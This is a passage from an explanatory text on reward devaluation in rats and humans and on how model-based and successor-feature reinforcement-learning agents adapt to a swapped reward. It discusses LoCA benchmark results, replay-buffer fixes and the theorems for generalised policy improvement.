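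The division may be less clear than the early studies suggested. Vandaele and colleagues recorded from neurons in both parts of the striatum and found that the difference between them faded with extended training. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* (2019) also links the dorsolateral striatum to performing action sequences, both innate ones such as grooming and learned ones such as balancing on a rotating rod. Damage there could therefore affect how a rat strings movements together as well as whether it forms habits.

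### The rat may have to taste the food again

Even a goal-directed rat can miss a change in what a food is worth to it. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar solution in a single session, then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, either immediately or after a delay. For the rats injected immediately, this one pairing with illness should have been enough to devalue the sugar, but in a later lever test, only those that had drunk the solution again after the illness pressed less.

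Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain this in two steps. The illness first creates a hidden link between the sugar and nausea. The rat then has to taste the sugar and find it disgusting before it values the sugar less. They call this second step *incentive learning*.

Rats also have to experience a reward's increase in value before they work harder for it. In 1992 Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never had before, then tested them when they were hungry. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry.

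An unannounced reward swap can cause the same problem in an artificial agent that plans with a learned estimate of the reward function. Suppose the warehouse robot plans this way, and the engineers swap the rewards for parcels and docking overnight. In the morning, the robot still computes the old values, 8.1 for turning left and 0.9 for turning right, and drives to the rack.

Planning makes the correction faster. If somebody lifts the robot onto the charging station, it records a reward of 10 for docking. If it relies on this single reading, it can compute a value of 9 for turning right at the junction without practising the turn. This beats the outdated 8.1 for turning left. From a spot closer to the rack it might still fetch a parcel, but that one trip would correct its estimate for parcels too. The rats benefited in the same way from a drink they had with no lever present. An engineer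 can also avoid the delay by overwriting the robot's estimate, which is not possible with a rat.

Rats don't always need to taste a food again before its loss of value changes their behaviour. In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Rescorla gave rats a single pairing of a food with illness and no chance to taste it again, and they still cut back on the action that had earned it. Balleine and colleagues thought the apparatus might explain this result. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel. Perhaps only the last action before the food responds directly to a change in the food's value.

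To test this, they taught 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. The rats first worked for water, then had one session working for sugar solution. Eight received the nauseating injection immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sugar. In the sugar session, both groups had performed the first action between 5 and 6 times a minute and the second between 6 and 7 times.

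The next day, with no liquid available, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats that had been ill straight after the sugar performed the second action less. In a later session, the rats could earn sugar again. Both groups started at similar rates, but the rats with the aversion quickly cut back on both actions. From that session alone, the researchers would have concluded that devaluation affected both actions alike.

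In a second experiment, every rat became ill immediately after the sugar session. Half then drank sugar solution again, while the others drank water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but made no further difference to the second. Balleine and colleagues suggest that two processes are at work, because actions close to the reward respond to the cues around it, while earlier actions depend on what the animal has learned about the reward's value by consuming it.

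A change of reward can therefore redirect one part of a sequence of actions and leave another unchanged. A rat in this state keeps taking the first step towards a drink but works less hard at the later steps. Agents that bootstrap also correct the values nearest the reward first, but for a different reason, since their corrections travel backwards one state at a time.

### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

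People respond to devaluation much as moderately trained rats do. Valentin and colleagues (2007) taught people two actions that each earned a different food, then fed them one of the foods until they wanted no more. When neither action produced food any longer, people cut back on the action that had earned the food they no longer wanted.

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues looked for the effect of long training in people. Participants learned to press keys for two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen. One group of 16 trained for one day, and another of 15 for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. The one-day group pressed less for that snack than for the other, while the three-day group kept pressing for both. Brain scans showed that activity in the back of the putamen, roughly the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum,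 increased with practice.

This was still the only published demonstration of its kind when de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, in which longer training failed to produce habits. Two repeated the task from the 2009 study, two trained people to avoid something unpleasant, and one told participants that certain outcomes had lost their value.

In the first avoidance experiment, 74 participants watched a screen where a white rectangle on the left or right warned of an electric shock to the wrist on that side. They could cancel the shock by pressing a foot pedal on the same side. A rectangle in the centre meant that no shock was coming. One group of 36 had two practice trials with each signal, and another of 38 had 33 trials with each. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks.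 In nine test trials without any shocks, the group with longer training did not press the pedal for the disconnected side more than the other group did.

Small samples don't easily explain the failures. De Wit and colleagues calculated from the size of the effect in the 2009 study that 16 people in total would give an 80 per cent chance of finding it again. They used at least 24 per group, enough to detect an effect about half as large. But they concede that the 2009 task was a poor guide to the sample sizes needed for their very different avoidance tasks.

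A better objection is that some of the long training was still fairly brief. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) also found no effect of training people five times as much, and suggests that practice may have to extend over several days. That could explain the failures in single-session tasks, but not why the two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment failed.

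Other groups also failed to repeat the result later, and they disagree about why. Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues suggested that most participants already have habits after the short training, so more practice can have little further effect. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) offers nearly the opposite explanation, that many participants never had habits. Experimenters can't make participants eat until they are sick of a snack, and some participants may stop early because overeating in front of others is embarrassing. If they still want the snack a little, pressing for it is goal-directed.

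To get round these problems, the 2026 study used money instead of snacks in a preregistered version of the experiment, with the plan fixed beforehand. Longer training again made no difference, which both explanations predict. Their predictions differ on how much people press for a thoroughly devalued reward after short training. If habits form almost immediately, people should keep pressing even then. The 2026 study concludes that poor devaluation had made goal-directed actions look like habits.

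Researchers have also changed the relation between the action and its result. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a test in which responding prevents the reward. A habit should persist anyway, but three days of training did not produce detectable habits on this test either.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) did find that people who trained for longer became less sensitive to devaluation. They trained by playing a game on their phones instead of in a laboratory. But the participants who played most keenly were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more practice and more rewards. The amount of practice alone evidently does not determine who forms a habit, which agrees with the findings on schedules and choice in rats.

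Time pressure may matter more. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people to press one of four keys in response to each of four symbols, then switched two of the correct keys. When participants had to answer very quickly, those with four days of practice were more likely than those with one day to press the old key. The experiment changed which response was correct but not the value of the outcome, so it is not quite a reward swap. According to Watson's chapter, Buabang and colleagues (2022) have also questioned whether the errors came from automatic responses or from outdated beliefs about what each key would earn.

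*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found a similar effect in people switching between two sets of learned behaviours. Those with more practice favoured the more familiar set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but most of this bias had gone when they took around two and a half to three seconds. Weak self-control or tiredness should have affected slow responses too, so the early bias probably came from the practice itself.

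## Does planning with a world model make the new reward take effect at once?

The warehouse robot that planned with a world model turned the right way on its first try after the swap. Any planner can do the same, with no relearning, if its world model is correct and it follows the consequences of its actions all the way to the end. The equation for the best achievable value of a state shows why:

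V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

R is the reward function, and P is the world model, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The swap replaces only R, so the agent already has everything it needs to compute the new values.

One way to compute them is *value iteration*. The agent starts with any set of values, applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state, and repeats with the results. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the agent can start from the stale values. If the worst of them is wrong by 10 and γ is 0.9, 66 sweeps bring every error below 0.01. The sweeps take computing time but no new experience, and the agent can finish them before it moves.

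Few agents can plan this thoroughly. A robot with a camera has too many possible states to sweep through, and the number of possible routes grows with every move the planner looks ahead. Many planners, including MuZero, therefore search only H moves ahead and rely on a learned critic for everything after that.

### A stale value at the end of the lookahead

Such a planner scores a route by adding the discounted rewards of the first H moves to γᴴV̂(s_H), where s_H is the state it expects to reach and V̂ is the critic's estimate of that state's value. After a reward swap, the new reward function gives the correct rewards for those H moves, but V̂ can still reflect the old reward function.

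Suppose γ is 0.9 and the engineers have moved the reward to a new goal. The agent can get there in three moves and receives a reward of 4 on the fourth, so this route is worth 0.9³ × 4 = 2.92. The region around the old goal is beside the agent in the other direction, and the agent cannot reach both. That region no longer gives any reward, but the stale critic still assigns every state in it a value of 10.

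| Moves looked ahead (H) | Score for the old goal | Score for the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.90 | 2.92 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 2.92 |
| 11 | 3.14 | 2.92 |
| 12 | 2.82 | 2.92 |

When the agent plans 5 moves ahead (H = 5), it heads for the old goal, although its world model and reward function are both correct. When it plans again from there, every plan still ends in a state to which the critic assigns a value of 10. The agent chooses the new goal only when H is at least 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to plan 95 moves ahead to do so.

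Correcting the critic also works, even if the correction is only approximate. At H = 5, the agent chooses the new goal once the critic's value for the old region falls below 4.94.

A standard bound gives the most that a critic's errors can cost such a planner. Suppose the critic is wrong by at most ε in any state. Looking ahead H moves with a correct model reduces this to an error of at most γᴴε in the score of a route. Two scores can be wrong in opposite directions, so the chosen move is at most 2γᴴε worse than the best one. The agent plans again at every step and could lose this much each time, with later losses discounted. The total loss is therefore at most

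2γᴴε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γᴴε / (1 − γ)

In the example, ε is 10 and the bound for H = 5 is 118, which guarantees nothing because the agent can lose at most 2.92. The bound drops below 2.92 at H = 41, though 12 moves are enough in practice. The bound requires more moves because it allows for critic errors that mislead the planner at every step. It also assumes that the planner considers every route of H moves. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 22 more moves of lookahead at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 230 more at 0.99.

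### A devaluation test for machines

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA, to measure how close working agents come to a full planner. The test has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the agent's world. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 at first and 1 later. Reaching T2 always gives 2, and nothing else gives a reward. These are the same rewards as for options A and B in the earlier examples, but here the agent has to travel to get them. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent inside it can't leave before the episode ends.

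The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains with a reward of 4 at T1 until everything it stores has settled.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1, and every episode starts inside the boundary. The agent can learn about the cut but cannot practise the routes that lead to T1 or visit T2.
3. The agent trains under the new rewards with access to the whole world. At intervals, the researchers pause its learning, start it about halfway between T1 and T2, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

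The second phase serves the same purpose as the devaluation stage in Adams and Dickinson's experiment, where rats learned to dislike a food while the lever was absent. If the agent goes straight to T2 at the start of the third phase, it must have combined the new reward with what it already knew about the rest of its world.

The *LoCA regret* adds up the agent's failures in the third phase:

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

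Here fᵢ is the fraction of trips that reach T2 in test i, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that fails every trip for 10,000 steps and succeeds on every trip after that has a regret of 10,000. For comparison, van Seijen and colleagues measured the regret of agents that skipped the first two phases and started on the new rewards.

They ran the test on a 25-by-4 grid and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The table gives some of their results, in thousands of training steps.

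| Task | Method | Regret without the first two phases | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Q-learning (model-free) | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Grid | Sarsa (model-free) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Grid | World model with value iteration at every step | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Grid | Same, learning the model at a tenth of the rate | 78.79 | 0.00 |
| Grid | World model, updating one state's value per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
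| Grid | Model predicting 1 step ahead | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| Grid | Model predicting 2 steps ahead | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| Grid | Model predicting 5 steps ahead | 34.51 | 34.77 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa (model-free) | 12.55 | 7.30 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best setting | 15.21 | 2.24 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, worst setting reported | 14.45 | 6.12 |

The agent that reran value iteration at every step had zero regret. When it learned its model at a tenth of the rate, it took far longer to master the task from scratch, but it still had no regret after the first two phases. The model-free agents had to relearn the way to T2 by trial and error.

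The agents that predicted several steps ahead did much worse than the one that predicted a single step, and the agent with the five-step model gained nothing from the first two phases. A one-step model needs only the current state and action to predict the next state. Where the agent will be in five steps also depends on what it does in between. The five-step model learned its predictions while the agent was heading for T1, so they reflected the old policy.

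MuZero, which had already reached record scores on Atari games, did better than Sarsa on Mountain Car but did not reach zero. Running 100 simulations per move instead of 50 made little difference. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that parts of MuZero that depend on its existing policy may be responsible, but say that more experiments are needed.

The lookahead example suggests another reason. A trip to either end state took 80 to 120 steps, but each simulation adds only one state to MuZero's search. With 50 simulations, the search could not reach either end state from the starting area, so every route in the search ended in a learned value.

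Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that an agent can gather new experience everywhere in the third phase, so better exploration or a better internal representation also lowers the regret. MuZero's lower regret therefore does not show that it was three times as good as Sarsa at planning. We can learn much about planning only from whether the regret is zero or more than zero.

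### Four ways to fail

Wan and colleagues therefore turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test. They test the agent during the second phase itself, starting it anywhere in the environment, and compare its average return with the best possible. To pass, an agent must come close to the best return in each of the first two phases. If an agent never masters the original task, the test is inconclusive, as it was when van Seijen and colleagues tried PlaNet, another planning agent, on Mountain Car.

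They first compared three simple planners on the grid, where a quarter of moves now went in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed. That planner used a one-step model and kept updating the values of states picked at random from the whole grid. The second planner was identical except that it updated only the state it was in. It was always inside the boundary around T1 during the second phase, so its values everywhere else stayed stale. The third used a two-step model, whose predictions still assumed the old policy.

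The two planners that failed also earned less than Sarsa. Sarsa had not adapted at all, so it kept going to T1 and collecting the reduced reward of 1. The failed planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

Correcting only some of the values can cause this. Suppose the second planner stands just outside the boundary, three moves from T1, with a discount factor of 0.97 and no random moves. The square inside the boundary now has its correct value of 0.97, but the square behind the planner still has its stale value of 3.65, so the planner steps back. The square it just left has a stale value of 3.76, higher than that of any square further away, so it steps forward again.

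Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn world models from camera images. PlaNet plans at decision time by searching for a good sequence of actions, and has no critic. DreamerV2 plans in the background, training an actor and a critic on imagined experience, and then acts using only the actor. Both had to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets in opposite corners and keep it there. T1 was the target with the one-way boundary.

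Neither agent passed, whether the researchers kept the replay buffer or cleared it at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. The two versions failed for different reasons.

With the old buffer in place, the world model kept learning from outdated rewards and overestimated the reward at T1. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, later repeated this test with DreamerV2 and found a predicted reward of about 2.5. The old rewards of 4 still raised the average, as they did for option A, so T1 looked better than T2. In the 2022 experiment, DreamerV2 stayed with the worse target even after much longer training in the third phase.

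With the buffer cleared, the world model learned the correct reward at T1 but lost its reward predictions for the rest of the world. All its new data came from inside the boundary, and a neural network that trains on a narrow range of data tends to overwrite what it learned from other data. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

Wan and colleagues list four failure modes: values that the agent updates only where it is, predictions that depend on the old policy, old data in a large buffer, and forgetting with a small one. MuZero has a version of the first. When it stores an experience, it also stores the value its search computed at the time, and it later trains its value network towards that stored value. During the second phase, the stored values for states outside the boundary never change. Removing old rewards from the buffer would not be enough for such an agent, because the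 buffer also holds old values.

An agent without neural networks did pass on Mountain Car. It was a modified version of *Dyna*, a family of methods that update values using both real experience and the model's predictions. The standard version failed, but it came close to the best return once Wan and colleagues changed it to plan from states it had visited. When they rebuilt this modified agent with neural networks, it failed, even with the best buffer size they found.

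### Forgetting only what is out of date

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which experiences the agent discards. Once the neighbourhood of a new entry holds a set number of entries, their buffer drops the oldest one in that neighbourhood rather than the oldest overall. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience near T1, while experience of T2 stays in the buffer.

The agent has to learn which states count as neighbours. At the start of training it moves at random, and a network learns to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other. The network stays fixed after that.

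With this buffer, a neural version of Dyna passed LoCA on Mountain Car and on a small grid that the agent saw as an image. On Mountain Car the buffer held only about 30,000 experiences, while the best ordinary buffer held all 4.5 million and still failed. On the image grid, the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return for a while, but then declined as experience from inside the boundary replaced everything else.

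PlaNet and DreamerV2 needed a different version because they learn from sequences of moves, and deleting single entries would leave gaps in them. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences and blanked out only the old rewards, so the agents could keep learning from the movements around T1. Both agents passed the test with the robot arm. DreamerV2 now predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 and still predicted the reward at T2. DreamerV2 also passed a harder version of the test, in which the targets changed position between episodes.

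The tests were fairly easy in other respects. Random movement was enough to explore them, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may also require changes to DreamerV2's planning.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the world model as well as the buffer. Their agent groups states by the reward they give and learns a separate model for each group. When it receives a reward unlike any it has seen, it identifies the group, clears that group's buffer and updates only that model. They report that this lets Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer adapt. In their harder versions of LoCA, the rewards are noisy or the floor near T1 becomes slippery when the reward changes. Grouping states by reward suits a change in one place, but it would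 help less if engineers replaced the whole reward function, because states that used to belong together might no longer do so.

### When engineers hand over the new reward function

The agents in these experiments had to learn the new reward from experience. Engineers who swap a reward function can instead replace the learned reward predictor with the new function and recalculate the reward in every stored experience. This solves only some of the four problems.

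| Problem in the LoCA tests | Does it remain after a handover? |
|---|---|
| Old rewards in a large buffer | No, if the engineers recalculate them |
| Forgetting with a small buffer | Not before the first move, but possible during later training |
| Stale values away from recent experience | Yes, until the agent retrains or recomputes them |
| Predictions that depend on the old policy | Yes, until the agent relearns them |

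A large buffer becomes an advantage once its rewards are recalculated. The agent also doesn't have to learn about the change by spending a whole phase next to T1, which had made its world model forget the rest of the environment.

PlaNet should therefore respond at once. It has no critic to go stale, and in the tests by Wan and colleagues it planned 50 steps ahead, about twice the distance to a target. It failed because its reward predictions were wrong, and giving it the new reward function would replace them. But none of the LoCA papers tried this, and it would work only if PlaNet's model of the arm's movements was accurate on the way to T2.

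DreamerV2 would not change its behaviour immediately, because its actor chooses the actions and still follows the policy it learned from the old reward. The engineers could first retrain the actor and critic on imagined experience scored by the new reward function. This would still count as redirecting the agent at once, since the retraining uses only imagined experience.

MuZero has more parts to correct, because its search ends in learned values, its policy network guides which moves it searches first, and its replay buffer contains old values.

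A handover also works only if the new reward depends on something the world model predicts. A model that predicts camera images or positions can support many different rewards. MuZero's internal states have to support predictions of reward, value and policy, but nothing in its training makes them keep details that didn't matter for the old task. If the warehouse robot had never received a reward for docking, the internal states of such a model might be the same for a robot at the charging station and one beside it. No reward function applied to those states could then reward docking correctly. LeCun's proposed architecture (examined in a later section) also relies on a cost module that scores predicted states.

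The model has to be accurate wherever the agent needs to go under the new reward. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that a model that is accurate only along the agent's usual route is good enough for a single task, but a small change in reward can make an entirely different route the best one. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* describes a related problem.

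In this 2025 work, DreamerV2's world model kept predicting harm from lava after the environment had changed, and the agent failed to adapt. DreamerV2 trains its actor only on imagined experience, so a wrong prediction of harm can keep it away from the place where it would learn that the prediction is wrong. Opening a shortcut caused a similar delay, and two of the agents tested took more than 25,000 steps to react.

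### Keeping the world model and retraining the rest

The four LoCA papers, dating from 2020 to 2024, cover MuZero, PlaNet, Dreamer and versions of Dyna, agents that now have successors. They don't cover TD-MPC2, a 2024 agent that plans a short way ahead and adds a learned value at the end of the plan. The lookahead example suggests that giving TD-MPC2 a new reward function would not be enough to redirect its behaviour unless its value estimates were retrained too.

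Several papers from 2026 keep a trained world model and replace or retrain other parts of the agent. Most use DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. None of them changes only the reward function, but each is relevant to part of such a change.

*Dream to Remember* (2026) describes how to add a reward for a new task to an existing world model. For each task, a small classifier learns from demonstrations to recognise the world model's internal states in which the robot has completed the task. An imagined state earns a reward of 1 if the classifier recognises it as a success and 0 otherwise. The world model's encoder, which turns observations into internal states, stays frozen. The paper doesn't train such a reward model for a second world model, because that world model is not accurate enough to improve a policy inside it.

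*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the retraining itself. Its DreamerV3 agents first explored without a task, earning rewards for things such as novelty or surprise. The task's rewards trained a separate reward predictor but did not affect the world model or the agents' exploration. The researchers then tested actors and critics that had learned the task entirely in imagination.

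On 25 simulated movement tasks, many of these agents matched agents trained on the task in the usual way. In another test, the agents explored the environment for a task that rewards a two-legged walker for standing. The best of them could then walk and run about as well as agents trained for those tasks, or nearly so. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools, the best agent reached only 51 per cent of the usual score.

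These results show that an actor can learn to pursue a reward before acting on it in the real environment, even if that reward never guided its exploration. However, exploring for its own sake gives an agent wide experience, and a robot that has spent weeks driving to the same rack would probably have a less useful world model for a new task.

Keller and colleagues also let agents continue learning in the real environment. They kept the world model and replay buffer, but replaced the actor, critic and reward predictor with untrained ones, which they trained briefly in imagination before real-environment learning resumed. After 500,000 steps in Craftax, the best of these agents scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to match it.

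Starting with a fresh critic avoids carrying over stale values, which training on imagined routes removes slowly. With the settings Keller and colleagues list, an imagined route lasts 15 steps and the discount factor is about 0.997, so the critic's estimate at the end of the route keeps 96 per cent of its weight. If the critic overrates every state by the same amount, each refit to these routes removes less than 5 per cent of the error.

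More training in imagination did not always help. When the researchers raised the number of imagined training updates from 5,000 to 50,000 and then to 500,000, the walker improved both at the start and after further practice. In Craftax, the first increase improved the starting score but made later learning worse. The second did not raise the starting score further and made later learning much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the world model simulated familiar situations well but was poor on those needed for further progress, so extra training tied the actor more closely to the familiar ones.

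The opposite case, where the world changes but the reward doesn't, shows what engineers should avoid discarding. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated walker walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the walker's motors. One version of the agent continued with its full buffer of about 150,000 experiences, another kept only the latest 10,000, and a third replaced the part of the world model that predicts movement.

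After gravity doubled, the agent that cut its buffer had an average return of 323 over the first 30,000 frames, against 268 for the agent that kept its old data and 171 for the agent with a new movement model. Over the next 60,000 frames, the agent that cut its buffer reached 459 and the one with a new movement model reached 441, while the one that kept its old data was at 256. Final results were similar with weaker motors. The experiment used only one task and three runs per condition, all starting from the same trained agent.

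When Yang raised gravity by only half, the agent that carried on as before recovered to about 900, while the one that cut its buffer levelled off at about 716. Discarding old experience did harm because much of it was still valid. Discarding all of it would be even worse after a reward swap, when all the recorded state transitions stay valid. Yang's method for detecting a change would not help either, because it detects a sudden rise in the model's next-state prediction errors, and replacing the reward function does not by itself increase those errors.

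Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, also changed the dynamics but kept the reward the same. They simulated a rover with a locked wheel, a spacecraft with three dead thrusters and a robot arm with a bent screwdriver. Their DreamerV3 agents kept the reward predictor and encoder frozen, updated the model of how the robot moves, and retrained the actor and critic in imagination, without receiving any new rewards.

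Within an hour of simulated operation, the agents recovered part of their performance on all three tasks. They did worse than agents that received the true rewards, and after the early gains their performance became unstable and declined, especially for the spacecraft and the arm. Orsula and colleagues think that updating the movement model gradually changed the internal states, until the frozen reward predictor could no longer predict rewards from them accurately.

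The same thing could happen after a reward swap if engineers attach a new reward predictor to the world model's internal states and then keep training the world model. The agent might follow the new reward at first and later drift away from it, even though the reward predictor had not changed. A reward function that uses predicted positions or other measurable quantities would be less prone to this drift, as long as the model kept predicting those quantities accurately.

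## Can successor features give correct values for a new reward without relearning?

The warehouse robot's cached values went stale because each stored only a total, not the parcels and dockings that contributed to it. The robot could instead store predictions of how many parcels and dockings to expect, and calculate their value only when it chooses an action. It would then not have to relearn slowly like a model-free agent or search like a planner.

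### Storing amounts instead of totals

At the junction, such a robot would store two amounts for each turn. The 0.81 is one parcel, discounted for two steps of delay.

| Turn | Parcels | Dockings | Value under the old rewards (10 and 1) | Value under the new rewards (1 and 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |

After the swap, the robot multiplies the same amounts by the new rewards and turns right on its first try.

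The general form comes from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They write the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as

r(s,a,s′) = φ(s,a,s′)·w

Here φ is a list of *features*, measurable facts about the move such as "picked up a parcel", and w is a list of weights for how much each feature is worth. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A reward swap changes w but not φ.

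Putting this into the definition of the value of an action gives

Qπ(s,a) = E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ]
= E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]·w
= ψπ(s,a)·w

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the average. The average that remains, ψ, is the list of *successor features*. It gives the expected total of each feature, with later amounts discounted, if the agent takes action a and then follows policy π. Given a new w, the agent can compute that policy's new values by multiplying each successor feature by its weight and adding the results.

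Barreto and colleagues built on the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It predicts how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. The value is the sum of these predictions, each multiplied by the reward in that state. For a building with 1,000 positions and four actions, a critic stores 4,000 values, while the successor representation stores 4 million numbers, because it predicts visits to every position for each position and action. If only parcels and dockings ever earn a reward, predicting just those two takes 8,000 numbers.

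An agent learns successor features with the same temporal-difference update that a critic uses, except that φ takes the place of the reward:

ψ(s,a) ← ψ(s,a) + α[ φ + γψ(s′,a′) − ψ(s,a) ]

The bracket now contains one prediction error per feature. The update doesn't use the reward, so old replay buffer entries do no harm here as long as they record the features.

The agent still needs the new weights. Engineers who write the new reward function in terms of the features can supply them directly. Otherwise the agent has to estimate them by regression, finding the weights that best predict the rewards it receives. With two features and no noise, one parcel and one docking are enough to determine the weights. Barreto and colleagues compare a change of weights to an animal's changing desire for food and water as it becomes hungry or thirsty. The next section covers whether brains store predictions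 of this kind.

Successor features also depend on how the environment works. If somebody moves the rack, the stored 0.81 is wrong whatever a parcel is worth. Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021), in *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*, warn that even a slight change in the environment can make the method perform worse. They treat the old predictions as noisy measurements of the new ones and correct them with fresh data. Changing only the reward avoids this problem because the environment stays the same.

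### The apple and the bell

The multiplication gives the right answer at the robot's junction because the old policy already took the best actions after either turn. It can give the wrong answer in a slightly longer task where the old policy doesn't do this.

An agent at a fork can go left or right. On the left is a room with an apple and a bell, and the agent can take only one of them. On the right is a spot where it finds a bell with probability 0.3. Either way, any reward comes on the second move, and the discount factor is 0.9. The old reward function gave 1 for an apple and 0 for a bell, so the agent learned to go left and take the apple. The new one swaps these two rewards.

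| First move | Apples predicted | Bells predicted | New value from the stored predictions | Best achievable new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The agent goes right and earns 0.27 on average, less than a third of what it could have earned, even though its successor features and weights are both correct. They give going left a value of 0, which is right for an agent that will then take the apple.

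If this agent were placed inside the room, it would apply the new weights to one predicted apple and one predicted bell, and take the bell instead of the apple. At the fork, however, it relies on a prediction it made when it still preferred apples. The swap therefore changes its choice in the room immediately, but not its choice at the fork. The multi-step world models in the LoCA tests also failed because their predictions assumed the old policy.

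Continued learning may not help, because a greedy agent keeps going right and never discovers the gain. If it sometimes went left, it would update its prediction assuming it would take the bell next. At a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted number of bells for going left would pass 0.27 on the fourth visit. An agent with a replay buffer could make the same four updates from old records of walking into the room, without any new experience, but it would still be relearning.

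Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample with the same structure. Their two tasks have identical moves and differ only in the rewards for two of them. The different rewards change the best action in the second state, and that change alone alters the successor features of the first state. They conclude that successor features do not carry over from one optimal policy to another, and that an agent facing a new task can use them only as a starting point.

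### Keeping more than one policy

Suppose the agent had once learned to collect bells and had also kept the predictions for that policy. Under the bell policy, going left leads to 0 apples and 0.9 bells. The agent applies the new weights to both sets of predictions and gets 0 for going left from the first set and 0.9 from the bell policy's set. Going right is worth 0.27 in both. The agent chooses the action with the highest value, so it goes left and takes the bell.

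Successor features allow any first action and follow the policy from there. The bell policy therefore only has to take the bell whenever it is in the room, even if it has never gone left itself.

Barreto and colleagues call this rule *generalised policy improvement*. In every state, the agent computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

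π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψπᵢ(s,a)·w

The agent applies the rule again at each step, so it can follow one stored policy for part of a route and another for the rest.

Their first theorem compares the resulting policy with the stored ones. If every stored value is within ε of the truth, then

Qπ(s,a) ≥ maxᵢ Qπᵢ(s,a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

With exact values, the combined policy is at least as good in every state as the best stored policy. It can do better than all of them if different stored policies are best in different states. Errors in the values weaken this guarantee more when the agent looks further ahead. An error ε of 0.01 weakens it by 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.9 and by 2 at 0.99.

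An agent that matches its best stored policy may still earn little reward. Suppose the room also contains a coin that neither policy takes, and the new reward function gives reward only for coins. Both sets of predictions then value going left at 0, so the agent is no better off than it was without them.

The second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one for the new weights w:

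Q*(s,a) − Qπ(s,a) ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × ( φmax minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Here wⱼ are the weights for which stored policy j is optimal, ‖w − wⱼ‖ is their distance from the new weights, and φmax is the length of the longest feature vector.

The proof takes three steps. First, if two reward functions never differ by more than δ on a single move, the discounted total that any policy earns differs by at most

δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ / (1 − γ)

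Second, a policy that was best under the old rewards can fall short of the best achievable total under the new ones by up to twice this amount, because the best total may rise by that much and the policy's own total may fall by that much. Third, δ is at most φmax times the distance between the two sets of weights. Adding the error term from the first theorem gives the bound.

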